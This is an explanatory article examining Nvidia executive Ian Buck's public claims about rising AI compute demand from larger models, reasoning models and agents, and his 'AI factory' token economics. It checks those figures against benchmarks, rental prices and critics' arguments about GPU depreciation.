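# Ian Buck on AI compute growth, inference demand and "AI factories"

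## Who Ian Buck is and what he has said since 2020

Ian Buck is a computer scientist who runs the data-center computing business of the chipmaker Nvidia, so he sells the hardware whose future demand he forecasts. As a doctoral student at Stanford University, he led the development of Brook, a programming language that let researchers use graphics chips for calculations unrelated to graphics. He told the trade publication AIwire that in the early 2000s he and Stanford colleagues including Pat Hanrahan also made an early attempt to speed up simulations of molecules on such chips. He joined Nvidia in 2004 and created CUDA, the software platform programmers use to run general calculations on the company's chips. According to Nvidia's biography, he is now vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing. "Hyperscale" refers to the largest cloud and AI companies, including Microsoft,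 Google, Amazon and Meta, and "high-performance computing" means supercomputing.

Buck's job also involves forecasting, because engineers must settle a chip's design well before customers use it. "AI is always surprising us," he told investors in June 2025, according to the transcript *NVIDIA at Bank of America Global Technology Conference* (2025). He said later in the session that he used to have to predict three years ahead, and that Nvidia's move to new designs every year had made this easier because the company could fix a wrong guess sooner.

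Buck argues publicly that larger models, reasoning models and AI agents each multiply the computing that AI needs, and that data centers have become "AI factories" that earn money by producing text. He made a simpler version of this argument in *NVIDIA Testimony* (2018), written for a House subcommittee hearing on February 14 of that year, where he said that a big AI problem takes "massive amounts of data", massive amounts of computing and talented data scientists. The timings he gave the lawmakers were all for building models. For example, one image-recognition system took a graduate student about a week to build on two Nvidia processors in 2012 and would have taken nearly a year without them.

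### From a question to an answer

One example illustrates most of the terms Buck uses in his talks. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether she can get from Leeds to Paris by train before noon.

A developer trained the model behind the chatbot long before the user typed anything. The model is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the computing that sets them. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. This work runs mainly on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once and that Nvidia first designed for video games. "Compute" is the usual word for the amount of computing used or available, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips.

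Training ends when the developer stops adjusting the parameters and puts the model into service. Inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests, begins when the question about the train arrives. In *GTC 2025 recap*, an attendee's account of Nvidia's yearly conference, Lockwood (2025) divides inference into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole question, plus anything earlier in the conversation, and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the rest one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. To avoid reprocessing that text for every token, the system stores its intermediate results in the KV cache (K and V stand for "key" and "value", the two kinds of result stored), which grows with the conversation. Prefill is limited mostly by the chips' capacity for arithmetic and decode mostly by how fast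 they can fetch data from memory, so some operators run the two phases on separate groups of chips.

A model may use only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, to produce a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, or "experts", and the model picks a few of them for each token. In June 2025 Buck gave the example of R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and said that about 38 billion of its parameters, or roughly one in eighteen, were active. He told journalists in March 2026 that running all of a model every time would be like "using your entire brain to do two plus two", according to 3DTested's transcript of the session, *GTC 2026* (2026). A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to the compute behind one answer, which depends as much on the number of tokens as on the number of active parameters.

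A reasoning model raises that number. Before it answers the traveller, it writes out intermediate steps, such as the first departure from Leeds, the change in London and the hour's time difference with France. She may never read these steps, but the model has to generate every token. An AI agent raises the number further. It might search the timetable, check for seats, pass part of the task to another model and read each result before choosing its next step. Prefill and decode therefore run many times without any further input from her.

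Nvidia calls a data center built for this work an AI factory, but the term has no fixed boundary. On its page for a September 2026 conference, Nvidia (2026) counts training among an AI factory's tasks. Buck gave investors a narrower description in June 2025: a data center with recent Nvidia GPUs, designed specifically for serving tokens to industry. His main measure of an AI factory is tokens per megawatt, meaning the tokens it produces each second for each megawatt of power. In an example from Nvidia's marketing, not from Buck, one megawatt of Hopper GPUs, an older generation, produces 180,000 tokens per second at maximum volume, or 225 per second for a single user at the fastest setting. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so the first figure comes to about 5.6 joules per token. The second figure reflects the speed a single user gets, which tokens per megawatt leaves out. An operator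 who groups many users' requests together gets more tokens in total, but each user waits longer.

Training and inference overlap more in practice than in the example, as Buck has often pointed out. He explained in March 2026 that to train a model to write code, the developer has the partly trained model write a program, runs and scores the program on an ordinary processor, and feeds the score into the next round of training. Writing the program is inference, even though it happens during training. Developers also use large models to produce material for training smaller ones, which is called distillation, and Buck told investors in 2025 that this was one of the big uses of GPUs. Companies also keep adjusting models after release. "It's not just fire and forget," Buck said in the interview reported in *Nvidia links AI factory economics to inference and efficiency* (Gayton, 2026). A forecast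 of "inference demand" can therefore include computing that doesn't directly serve customers.

### What he said, when and to whom

Buck speaks mostly to people who buy Nvidia's hardware, invest in the company or write about it. The record of these talks is uneven.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2022 | Computex keynote, online | Computer industry and press | Company report; press reports |
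| June 5, 2024 | Bank of America technology conference | Investors | Transcript, for sale |
| June 4, 2025 | Bank of America technology conference | Investors | Machine-made transcript |
| August 2025 | AIwire interview | Readers in scientific and technical computing | Printed questions and answers |
| September 9, 2025 | AI Infra Summit keynote | Infrastructure specialists | Organizer's summary; press report |
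| October 13, 2025 | OCP Global Summit talk | Data-center hardware specialists | Press report |
| March 2026 | Press session at GTC, Nvidia's conference | Journalists | Transcript |
| September 15, 2026 | AI Infra Summit keynote | Engineers, architects and executives | Chinese rendering |
| October 1, 2026 (publication) | Interview at a CoreWeave event | Technology-business viewers and readers | Press report with quotations |

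Few of Buck's statements from 2020 to 2023 are on record, and nearly all of them come from one dated address, the Computex keynote of May 2022. Buck spoke first of six Nvidia executives and described how data centers were turning into AI factories, a change that he said required the company to reimagine the data center, according to Nvidia (2022). Several outlets covered the event, but they add little independent evidence. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific's *NVIDIA announces a spate of new innovations at Computex 2022* (2022) follows the company's report closely, including the photo caption. Manila Bulletin's *Everything everywhere from gaming to data centers to robotics transformed by AI* (2022) attributes to Buck the broader point that AI was transforming large markets. The only evidence for 2020 is his recollection, in June 2025, of the launch of the A100, then Nvidia's new data-center GPU.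 He thought he had still been talking about ResNet, an image-recognition network, at the time.

One keynote cannot show how Buck's views changed within those four years, but it does show that he was calling data centers AI factories six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This was also well before the reasoning models and agents on which he now bases his case for rising demand.

By 2024 model size was a main theme. Thomson StreetEvents' *NVIDIA Corp at Bank of America Global Technology Conference Transcript* (2024) is a paid document, so the freely available evidence of what Buck said about size is his own recollection a year later, when he spoke again with the same host, the bank's semiconductor analyst Vivek Arya. Buck said that when they had last talked, models with more than a hundred billion parameters were rare, but that this size was now the minimum for a serious contender and developers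 were already using models with a trillion. Because he was summarizing his earlier position from memory, his account is better evidence of the theme than of any particular forecast.

By the June 2025 session, the focus had shifted to reasoning models. Arya opened with DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model had shaken Nvidia's investors that January, and asked what it meant for them. Buck replied that R1 had made reasoning models commonplace, and that these models enlarge the market for inference because they generate far more tokens per answer. He also kept to his older theme of model size, arguing that size determined how much knowledge a model held and reasoning determined how well it used that knowledge, so developers would want more of both. Nvidia (2025) had listed the session among its events for the financial community, and Arya read out the usual warning that it contained forward-looking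 statements. The transcript needs careful reading because it renders 2030 as "02/1930" and, in an answer about how hard inference is, Buck appears to say that Nvidia "thrives at things that aren't hard", almost certainly the reverse of what he meant.

Later that summer he made the point about reasoning more bluntly, telling AIwire that "every modern AI model is a reasoning engine" and that reasoning was fundamentally a problem of inference. Asked about the next big shift, he named agents and AI that controls robots and vehicles. The printed answers include headings and lists of products, and look more like a prepared statement than speech. In two autumn talks he turned to engineering. At the AI Infra Summit in September, he described inference as a balance between responsiveness, total output, model size and energy use, Converge Digest reported. The organizer's summary, in the *Hyperscaler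 Insights Report*, adds that coding and video generation now required models to process millions of input tokens. In October he presented a roadmap that covered whole data-center systems as well as GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's Ian Buck* (2025).

Agents became Buck's main subject in 2026. At the March press session he described a world of "agents talking to agents at machine speed", with no human pauses to slow the work. He called such agents the "next tier" and said that most of the market still consisted of chatbots, recommendation systems, research tools and jobs that nobody waits for. The new low-latency hardware he was presenting, he conceded, would not add value to all of these. He was answering a journalist's technical question, which leaves less room for salesmanship than a keynote does.

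Six months later Buck devoted his whole keynote at the AI Infra Summit to agents. Nvidia advertised more than 8,000 attendees for the event. The fullest text is Andy730's Chinese article *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*. It does not name the event, but its opening line nearly repeats the keynote's title, and its topics match the company's program. In it Buck puts the difference between the chatbot conversations of 2023 and the work of agents at a factor of one hundred. The article's exact wording and small numbers are unreliable. It puts Buck's time at Nvidia at nearly 26 years, although every biography has him joining in 2004, and it lists 188 cores for Nvidia's Vera processor, although Buck had told the press 88.

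Buck's factor of one hundred is also easy to confuse with an earlier one from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who announced a hundredfold rise in token generation at GTC in March 2025. According to Lockwood, Huang multiplied ten times more tokens per request by a tenfold increase in speed, and Lockwood considered both tens "completely made up". Buck's figure comes from a comparison based on a benchmark of agents at work. Buck appears in Lockwood's notes on the 2025 conference as a speaker on circuit boards and processor design.

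Buck made his latest statement on record at an event held by CoreWeave, which rents out computing on Nvidia's GPUs. He compared AI factories with ordinary ones: "Instead of cars or devices or PCs, it's tokens," as Gayton quotes him. He also described the hardware as an asset that earns revenue and gains value. CoreWeave had reason to welcome that message, and so did Buck's employer, Nvidia, which supplies CoreWeave and, the two companies announced, has bought $2 billion of its stock.

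## Why Buck expects AI to need much more computing

A model does about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, with each active parameter for every token it reads or writes. An answer therefore takes roughly twice as many operations as the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Buck usually supports his three arguments, about larger models, reasoning models and agents, with other measures, such as total parameters, dollars or input length. These can grow much faster than the amount of computing.

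### Larger models

In *NVIDIA at Bank of America Global Technology Conference*, from June 2025, Buck explained why he expected models to keep growing beyond the 100 billion parameters that had become standard. A first-grader has to carry the one to add 50 and 50, he said, while an adult just knows the answer. Developers can similarly teach a model to answer directly by training it on answers that an earlier version reasoned out at length. On this account, every user question produces material for the next round of training, and the model needs more parameters to hold what it has learned.

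By the same argument, some of the growth in model size should slow the growth in tokens, because a model can skip the reasoning when the answer is already stored in it. Buck acknowledged that models with more knowledge answer faster or more cheaply. Multiplying his figures for the two kinds of growth would therefore overstate the total.

His host, Vivek Arya, asked whether developers were getting less benefit from each increase in model size, and mentioned reports that Meta was disappointed with its very large model, Behemoth. Buck said he wouldn't "get too hung up" on that case, because a company has trouble launching an open model that isn't world class when its brand is at stake. He said developers build larger models because they add value, but he gave no measurement of how much value each increase adds.

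Arya also asked what size of model Buck would be discussing a year later. Buck gave no figure, but said that everyone was now getting to a trillion parameters and that people were talking about ten trillion. Fourteen months later, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported tests of two openly available Chinese models with more than a trillion parameters: DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about 1.6 trillion, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. The article put Anthropic's largest models in the same range as Kimi K3. So Buck was right that trillion-parameter models would become ordinary, but ten trillion is still well above the size of any of these models.

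The arithmetic that models do has grown far less than their size because they use mixture of experts. In each layer, a small router scores the experts and chooses among them. Buck said R1 has about 250 experts, plus a shared one that every token passes through. He described the outcome as a race between total size and active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per token |
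|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | about 38 billion | about 76 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | about 98 billion |

Llama 70B is an older model from Meta that uses all its parameters for every token. V4 Pro has about 23 times as many parameters but does less arithmetic per token.

Larger models do need much more memory. An operator has to keep every expert loaded, because different users' requests use different ones. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a single server of B200s, one of Nvidia's recent GPUs, according to Quilici and colleagues, so the operator has to spread it over several servers connected by a fast network. As models grow, the minimum number of chips needed to run them rises, along with the memory and networking around those chips, and Nvidia sells that networking too. Developers also make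 models smaller. Buck said that for a narrow task they can distill a trillion-parameter model down to 70 billion parameters, or even 7 billion.

### Longer answers

Buck compared two models' answers to the same question to show how reasoning increases demand. Llama 70B answers in about a hundred words, or some 200 tokens. R1 first writes about a thousand words of reasoning, checking its result twice, and then gives a hundred-word answer. Buck said R1 used 13 times as many tokens. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens too, and R1's tokens cost more, at about $1 per million compared with $0.60 for Llama. He concluded that reasoning had made the market for inference about "20x" larger.

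| | Llama 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 200 | 2,600 | 13 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.60 | $1.00 | 1.7 |
| Revenue from 1,000 answers | $0.12 | $2.60 | about 22 |
| Operations per token | 140 billion | 76 billion | 0.54 |
| Operations per answer | 28 trillion | 198 trillion | about 7 |

R1 produces 13 times as many tokens as Llama at 1.67 times the price, so it brings in about 22 times the revenue per answer, which Buck rounded to 20. The computation per answer rises only about sevenfold, because R1 has roughly half as many active parameters as Llama. (DeepSeek's own count is 37 billion, not 38 billion, which barely changes the result.) At these prices, R1's operator earns about three times as much per operation as Llama's.

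Revenue can also change over time without a matching change in computing. If competition halved the price of R1's tokens, Buck's figure of 20 would fall to about 11, even though the chips did the same work. His figure also assumes that every customer switches from a model like Llama to one like R1 and keeps asking the same number of questions.

The sevenfold estimate is probably too low for the full cost of the hardware. It leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more work as the text grows, so it adds more to R1's long answers than to Llama's short ones. The estimate also leaves out the time chips spend fetching parameters from memory, which often limits decoding speed, and R1 has almost ten times as many parameters to store. These two factors may help explain why an R1 token sold for more than a Llama token although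 it took about half the arithmetic. Customers may also have paid more for better answers.

Buck expected developers to keep choosing longer answers because longer reasoning is more accurate. He said that DeepSeek's newly updated R1 scored 89% on a math benchmark, up from about 70%, because DeepSeek had taught it to write twice as many tokens. The benchmark was the AIME, a competition for American high-school students. DeepSeek's release notes for the update, R1-0528, report similar results. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 70% to 87.5%, and the average number of tokens per question rose from about 12,000 to 23,000. The share of wrong answers fell by more than half, while token use slightly less than doubled. However, DeepSeek had also trained the model further, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

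The same notes show how much the computing depends on the question. One AIME problem takes 23,000 tokens, almost nine times as many as the everyday question in Buck's example. A single multiplier for "reasoning" hides this variation, and the average depends on what people ask. Arya suggested that DeepSeek's economical methods might lower spending. Buck disagreed, arguing that developers everywhere were using such methods and were still short of computing. That claim can only be tested against wider trends.

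### Agents and the "100 times" claim

By September 2026 Buck was comparing whole chat and agent workloads. In Andy730's Chinese text of his keynote, he recalls that the chat benchmarks of 2023 assumed about 1,000 tokens of input and roughly three turns, with a person reading each answer before typing the next question. For agents he gives an average input of 142,000 tokens, taken from a benchmark called AgentX, and 65 turns. He repeats that human pauses don't slow agents down. He adds that agents start subagents, further copies of a model that each work on part of the task, and that they run tools on ordinary processors, which are now scarce too.

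Buck describes a hundredfold increase "in purely numerical terms", to translate the Chinese literally, but it is unclear what increased. By his figures, input length grew 142 times and the number of turns about 22 times, which multiply to more than 3,000. The hundredfold increase is therefore most likely a rounded figure for input length, which he gives in the next sentence. Between the two figures, he cautions that the AgentX data can't be said to represent everyone. In a quotation highlighted at the top of the article, he goes further than in this transcript, saying without this caution that the demand for computing power in AgentX rose 100 times.

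#### What AgentX records

SemiAnalysis built AgentX to compare how well different chips and software serve agents. Staff volunteers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a program that recorded the length and timing of each request. The published dataset contains 393 of these sessions without their original text, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*. The benchmark replays them with synthetic text of the same length and measures how fast a system responds and how much it produces. The 142,000-token figure therefore describes the recorded traffic, and AgentX does not estimate how much computing the world's agents use. Nvidia created the replay software, but SemiAnalysis maintains its own version to stay neutral.

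Buck's "average" is a median of 142,016 input tokens per request. The mean was probably higher, since an earlier build of the dataset, SemiAnalysis' *cc-traces-weka-061526* (2026), contains 12.6 billion input tokens in 60,996 requests, or about 207,000 each. However, SemiAnalysis left out every session with fewer than 20 requests, which removes the short jobs.

The methodology doesn't include the figure of 65 turns. In the earlier build, the main agents took 38,529 turns in 233 sessions, an average of about 165 per session. A few very long sessions can raise the average far above what is typical, so 65 could still be accurate for an ordinary session.

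#### Why long inputs need less computing than they seem to

An agent resends its whole history with every request: the instructions, the files it has read, its tool results and everything it has written so far. The KV cache lets the system process only the new text each time. Without it, 65 requests of 142,000 tokens would require processing about 9.2 million tokens.

SemiAnalysis's *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* illustrates this with the last request of a 20-request session. The system takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, processes 1,600 new ones and writes 390, so less than 1% need full processing. An older SemiAnalysis test, modeled on simple single requests, uses 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The agent's input is more than 200 times longer, yet in both cases the system processes or writes about 2,000 new tokens. This example seems typical. In the wider collection from which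 SemiAnalysis chose its sessions, requests average about 180,000 tokens and the cache supplies 99% of the input, which leaves roughly 1,800 new tokens.

If each request involves about the same amount of new text, the extra computing comes mainly from the number of requests. Going from three turns to 65 is a 22-fold increase, and going to 165, the average in the earlier build, is a 55-fold increase. Subagents added almost 60% more requests in that build, and applying that increase to both figures gives a range of 35 to 87 times. This is a rough estimate for one long coding session compared with one short chat on the same model. Buck's hundredfold figure is therefore not wildly high for the heaviest users, even though input length is the wrong reason for it.

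Reading from the cache still takes computing, because attention has to compare each new token with everything stored. Buck noted in the keynote that long contexts add computing for this reason. The cache also takes up GPU memory, and when that runs out, operators move part of the cache to the server's main memory. In one test that Quilici and colleagues describe, the system reloaded 32,000 tokens from there in 0.32 seconds, against about 2.5 seconds to recompute them. Careless caching can slow an agent down. *Don’t Break the Cache* (2026) attributes this to time spent storing tool results that no later session will use, and reports that caching only the agent's fixed instructions gave the most consistent benefit.

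#### Where people still set the pace

Buck's point about human pauses holds within a task. In the AgentX sessions, the median gap between turns was 3.84 seconds, mostly time for tools to run, and only about 10% of gaps lasted more than a minute. Quilici and colleagues think those long gaps were probably waits for a person.

People still decide when the next task starts. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that users took a median of 1.4 minutes to send their next request after the agent finished. The average was 46.7 minutes because some users left for hours. The model was also idle for much of the time the agent was working. It wrote for about 13 seconds at a time, and each tool call took about 18 seconds.

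Faster turns pack the same arithmetic for a given task into less time, so an operator needs more chips to serve the same number of active users at once. Long human pauses can add arithmetic to a task. Anthropic by default keeps an idle cache for five minutes, so if a user returns after lunch, the system may have to process the entire history again. For a request of 142,000 tokens, that means processing about 70 times as much new text as usual, and in this case input length does measure the computing.

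#### How typical the benchmark is

Quilici and colleagues consider their data fairly representative of coding, because so much of the world's agentic coding goes through Claude Code. They also write that agents now generate most commercial inference traffic. But they warn that the lengths depend on the program that runs the agent, and Claude Code adds an unusual amount of its own text. Their volunteers were also heavy users at a firm that studies AI hardware.

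Other measurements support Buck's caution. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a rival benchmark that also replays real coding sessions, has inputs averaging about 27,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the AgentX median. Nvidia has also published a much smaller multiple than Buck's. Its post about its AgentX results cites OpenRouter data in which one agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. OpenRouter passes users' requests on to many companies' models, and its data cover 100 trillion tokens from many kinds of use, so they are probably a better guide to average demand than one firm's coding sessions.

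## Data centers as "AI factories"

More demand for tokens helps Nvidia's customers only if they can sell the tokens at a profit. Buck compares a data center to a factory to argue that they can. Jensen Huang had used the phrase "AI factory" by March 2022, when he introduced the Hopper GPUs, two months before Buck's Computex keynote. Huang described a factory that turned data into intelligence, which is hard to count. Buck treats tokens as the product instead, so an operator can count the output, price it and compare the price with the cost of production.

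In *NVIDIA at Bank of America Global Technology Conference*, Vivek Arya asked how large the market for government-backed AI could become. Buck answered that about 100 AI factories were under construction around the world, and gave investors his token-based definition of an AI factory while explaining that number. Arya asked whether each one cost about a billion dollars, and Buck left the question of size to his colleagues. He mentioned a "billion dollar AI factory" elsewhere in the session, but the count sets no minimum size, so it doesn't imply $100 billion of construction. One of his examples, a site with about 10,000 GPUs in Taiwan, exists to help the country's industries and may never sell tokens on the open market.

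### What a factory earns and spends

The economics come down to two formulas:

- Revenue = tokens sold × price per token
- Cost per token = total cost ÷ tokens produced

Nvidia claims in its marketing that one megawatt of Hopper GPUs can produce 180,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a one-megawatt site running nonstop would produce about 5.7 trillion tokens a year. Those tokens would bring in about $5.7 million at $1 per million, the price Buck quoted for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

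| Share of capacity sold | Price per million tokens | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1.00 | $5.7 million |
| Half | $1.00 | $2.8 million |
| All | $0.10 | $570,000 |
| Half | $0.10 | $280,000 |

All of these cases assume the setting that produces the most tokens. At the fastest setting, the same megawatt gives one user 225 tokens per second, which would earn only about $7,100 a year at $1 per million tokens. That user would have to pay 800 times as much per token to match the revenue from the slower setting. Buck says customers pay more for faster answers, so operators choose a speed between these extremes.

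Costs fall much less than revenue when business is slow, because the owner has already paid for the GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the full cost of owning an H100, the main Hopper GPU, at $1.17 an hour for a very large company. If each GPU needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server and cooling, a megawatt supports about 700 GPUs, which together cost about $7.2 million a year. The example site would therefore lose money even when fully used. At $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity alone would cost $700,000 a year, more than the site earns after a tenfold price fall.

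Real Hopper sites can do much better than this, because output depends heavily on the model and software. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a firm that tracks computing prices, estimates that running open models on rented GPUs costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens when the GPUs are fully used. Costs this low help an efficient operator, but they also let competitors charge far less than $1.

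#### Faster chips or cheaper chips

In Andy730's Chinese text of the September 2026 keynote, Buck argues that the best way to lower the cost of a token is to make each generation of hardware much faster. He says a cheaper GPU or network improves one small part of a huge data center, while a rack that is 10 or 30 times faster spreads the cost of the whole site over more tokens.

Suppose a site costs $100 million over its life and GPUs account for half of that. Halving the price of the GPUs cuts the cost per token by 25%, and even free GPUs would cut it by only 50%. Doubling the GPUs' output at the original price also cuts it by 50%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 90%.

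But faster GPUs also cost more. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) estimate that owning one of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the older GB200, both from the previous Blackwell generation. A buyer can work out how much cheaper a token becomes by dividing the gain in output per GPU by the rise in cost per GPU. Buck told investors in 2025 that the cost of computing was rising "in percents" and the benefit "in x factors". The 51% cost increase from GB300 to Rubin fits that description, but Rubin costs almost twice as much as the GB200.

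Buck's reasoning applies equally to a competitor's chips. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) found that on one model in the AgentX benchmark, Nvidia's first response to Google's TPUv7 chip was still 1.64 times worse per dollar for outside customers across most speeds. On Kimi K3, they found the two companies' best systems competitive with each other.

#### Why Buck counts tokens per megawatt

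"Our data centers are measured not in square footage, but in megawatts," Buck said at the 2025 AI Infra Summit, according to Converge Digest. A site can draw only as much power as its grid connection allows. If it can sell every token it produces, its revenue is its megawatts times tokens per megawatt times the price per token. Only new hardware or better software can raise the number of tokens per megawatt. Operators normally reserve enough power for every rack to peak at once. Buck promotes software that caps each rack's power use, which he says fits up to 40% more racks into the same power allowance.

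The measure is less useful when customers are scarcer than power. Producing ten times as many tokens per megawatt doesn't bring in ten times the revenue if most go unsold or the extra supply lowers the price. In that case, cost per token matters more, and a slower chip that its owner has already paid for may be the better choice.

### The promised returns

At the Bank of America conference in June 2024, Buck told investors that each dollar a cloud company spent on Nvidia GPUs could return $5 over four years if the company rented them out, or $7 if it used them for inference. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had given the same figures two weeks earlier and based the $7 on selling tokens from Meta's Llama 3 at the prices of the time. Both figures are revenue, before the costs of electricity, buildings, staff and interest.

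For a GPU that costs $30,000, a fivefold return over four years means $150,000, or about $4.28 an hour around the clock. H100s didn't rent for that much in 2026. In mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, a GPU rented continuously for four years would return about $3.20 per dollar. The $7 return depends on token prices instead. If those prices halved every year, it would fall to about $3.30.

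Nvidia made a much larger claim in October 2025, in its marketing rather than through Buck. It said that a $5 million investment in a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, could generate $75 million in revenue from DeepSeek-R1 tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that would require selling 75 trillion tokens. To do so in four years, the rack would have to sell about 595,000 tokens per second continuously, with no drop in price. The claim again leaves out running costs.

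Rental prices suggest that operators expect to earn far less. In September 2026 the B200, a closely related GPU, rented for $6.75 an hour. At that rate, 72 of them would bring in about $17 million over four years. If renters could reliably turn $17 million of computing into $75 million of sales, competition among them would push the price up. GB200 racks connect their GPUs better than ordinary B200 servers do, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

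### How much better Vera Rubin is

Buck's strongest performance claim is that the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest rack, produced 30 times the output of the previous generation on agents' work, and up to 60 times in some conditions. In the September keynote, he presented these figures as results from SemiAnalysis' agent benchmark. However, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* states that the company ran the tests itself with the AgentX workload and that SemiAnalysis had yet to review them. Nvidia had earlier forecast a gain of up to ten times over Blackwell.

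The 30-fold figure also applies to a single speed. In its technical post, NVIDIA gives it for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user, compared with a GB300 rack. The GB300 rack is older and has a lower top speed. Its total output drops steeply near that limit, so the ratio between the two systems rises sharply.

Ibarra and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters. They compared their own tests of Blackwell with CoreWeave's published Rubin results for DeepSeek-R1, which they hadn't verified. CoreWeave and Nvidia had advertised a tenfold gain over a GB200 running 2025 software. Software had improved that older rack's output per megawatt more than fourfold in three months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026).

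| Test | Compared with | Tokens per second per user | Rubin's gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents | GB300 | 160 | up to 30 times |
| CoreWeave, DeepSeek-R1, single questions | GB200 with 2025 software | about 150 | about 10 times |
| CoreWeave against SemiAnalysis tests, DeepSeek-R1 | GB300, July 2026 | up to 100 | about 2 times |
| CoreWeave against SemiAnalysis tests, DeepSeek-R1 | GB300, July 2026 | about 200 | about 4 times |
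| MLPerf, Kimi K3, agents | GB300 | at least 50 | about 11 times |

Ibarra and colleagues note that the 150 tokens per second in CoreWeave's comparison is about 50% faster than the "fast mode" of today's leading models. So customers now mostly buy slower speeds, at which Rubin's lead on R1 is about twofold. Buck expects them to move to faster speeds, because he says agents need at least 100 tokens per second, and ideally 200 to 250.

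The R1 test probably understates what Rubin can do for agents. Rubin has more memory than Blackwell and reads it faster, which helps most with very large models and long histories, and the test had neither. The best evidence of a larger gain comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin produced 41,414 tokens per second using 100.9 kilowatts, while GB300 produced 2,210 using 60 kilowatts. Per kilowatt, that is about 410 tokens per second for Rubin and 37 for GB300, an elevenfold gain. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result but not yet Rubin's.

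A gain of about ten times is therefore plausible for agents running a very large model. The figure of 30 times is still Nvidia's own and applies at a favorable speed. SemiAnalysis had added Rubin to its public benchmark suite by November, so outsiders can check these figures.

### Whether old GPUs keep their value

Buck thinks older GPUs remain valuable after faster ones arrive. In the interview that Gayton reported, he called Nvidia's hardware "appreciating, revenue-generating, fungible, durable". In the keynote, he said that Google's cloud still offered Volta GPUs, which are almost ten years old, and that the hourly price of renting an A100, launched in 2020, had risen over time. By "fungible" he means the same GPU can run almost any model or calculation, so an owner can move it to easier work as it ages.

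A rising rent doesn't by itself make a GPU appreciate, because each year the GPU has fewer years left to be rented out. A GPU with four years of work left will have three a year later, so its rent must rise by a third in that time for the remaining income to be the same. In 2025 Buck gave investors the more conventional advice that the buyer of an AI factory had to recover the cost over five years, and so should choose hardware that could run whatever models came along.

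#### The critics' case

Accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect it to be useful. A company that buys $60 billion of servers records a cost of $20 billion a year if it assumes a three-year life, but $10 billion if it assumes six. Assuming six years instead of three adds $10 billion to profit in each of the first three years without bringing in any more cash.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the largest technology companies of using this assumption to inflate their profits. He argued in November 2025 that Nvidia replaced its products every two or three years, while its customers assumed they would last longer. He estimated that these companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. His best point was that a chip can be in use without being valuable. An owner will keep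 an old GPU running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep, even if it never earns back its purchase price.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciated their GPUs over four to six years because the GPUs lasted that long. It added that A100s were still heavily used and profitable to run. Software updates support this argument, since they can greatly increase a GPU's output after purchase. But they also increase the output of everyone else's GPUs, which tends to lower the price of tokens.

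#### Rental prices in 2026

For part of 2026, rents supported Buck's view. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the H100's hourly rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, citing figures from Ornn. The H100 was four years old, and two newer generations were on the market. A rise that fast probably made H100s more valuable for a time. 정 attributes the increase to companies renting H100s because they couldn't get enough Blackwell and Rubin GPUs.

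The market was volatile, though, and its prices are hard to measure. In October, the median advertised rent was $3.53, almost 30% above the transaction index of $2.74, EconoTimes reported. By late November, a sudden excess of supply had left sellers with unsold servers and was pushing rents down, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

#### Can both of Buck's claims hold?

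If renters could get as many new GPUs as they wanted, they would pay for an old one only in proportion to its output. Buck said in 2025 that customers moving from Hopper to the standard eight-GPU Blackwell servers immediately got about three times the inference performance. A Hopper H100 should then rent for about a third of the Blackwell B200's September price, or $2.25 an hour. It rented for $3.28, so scarcity seems to have added about a dollar. By the same reasoning, if the B200 were ten times as productive, the H100 should have rented for only 68 cents.

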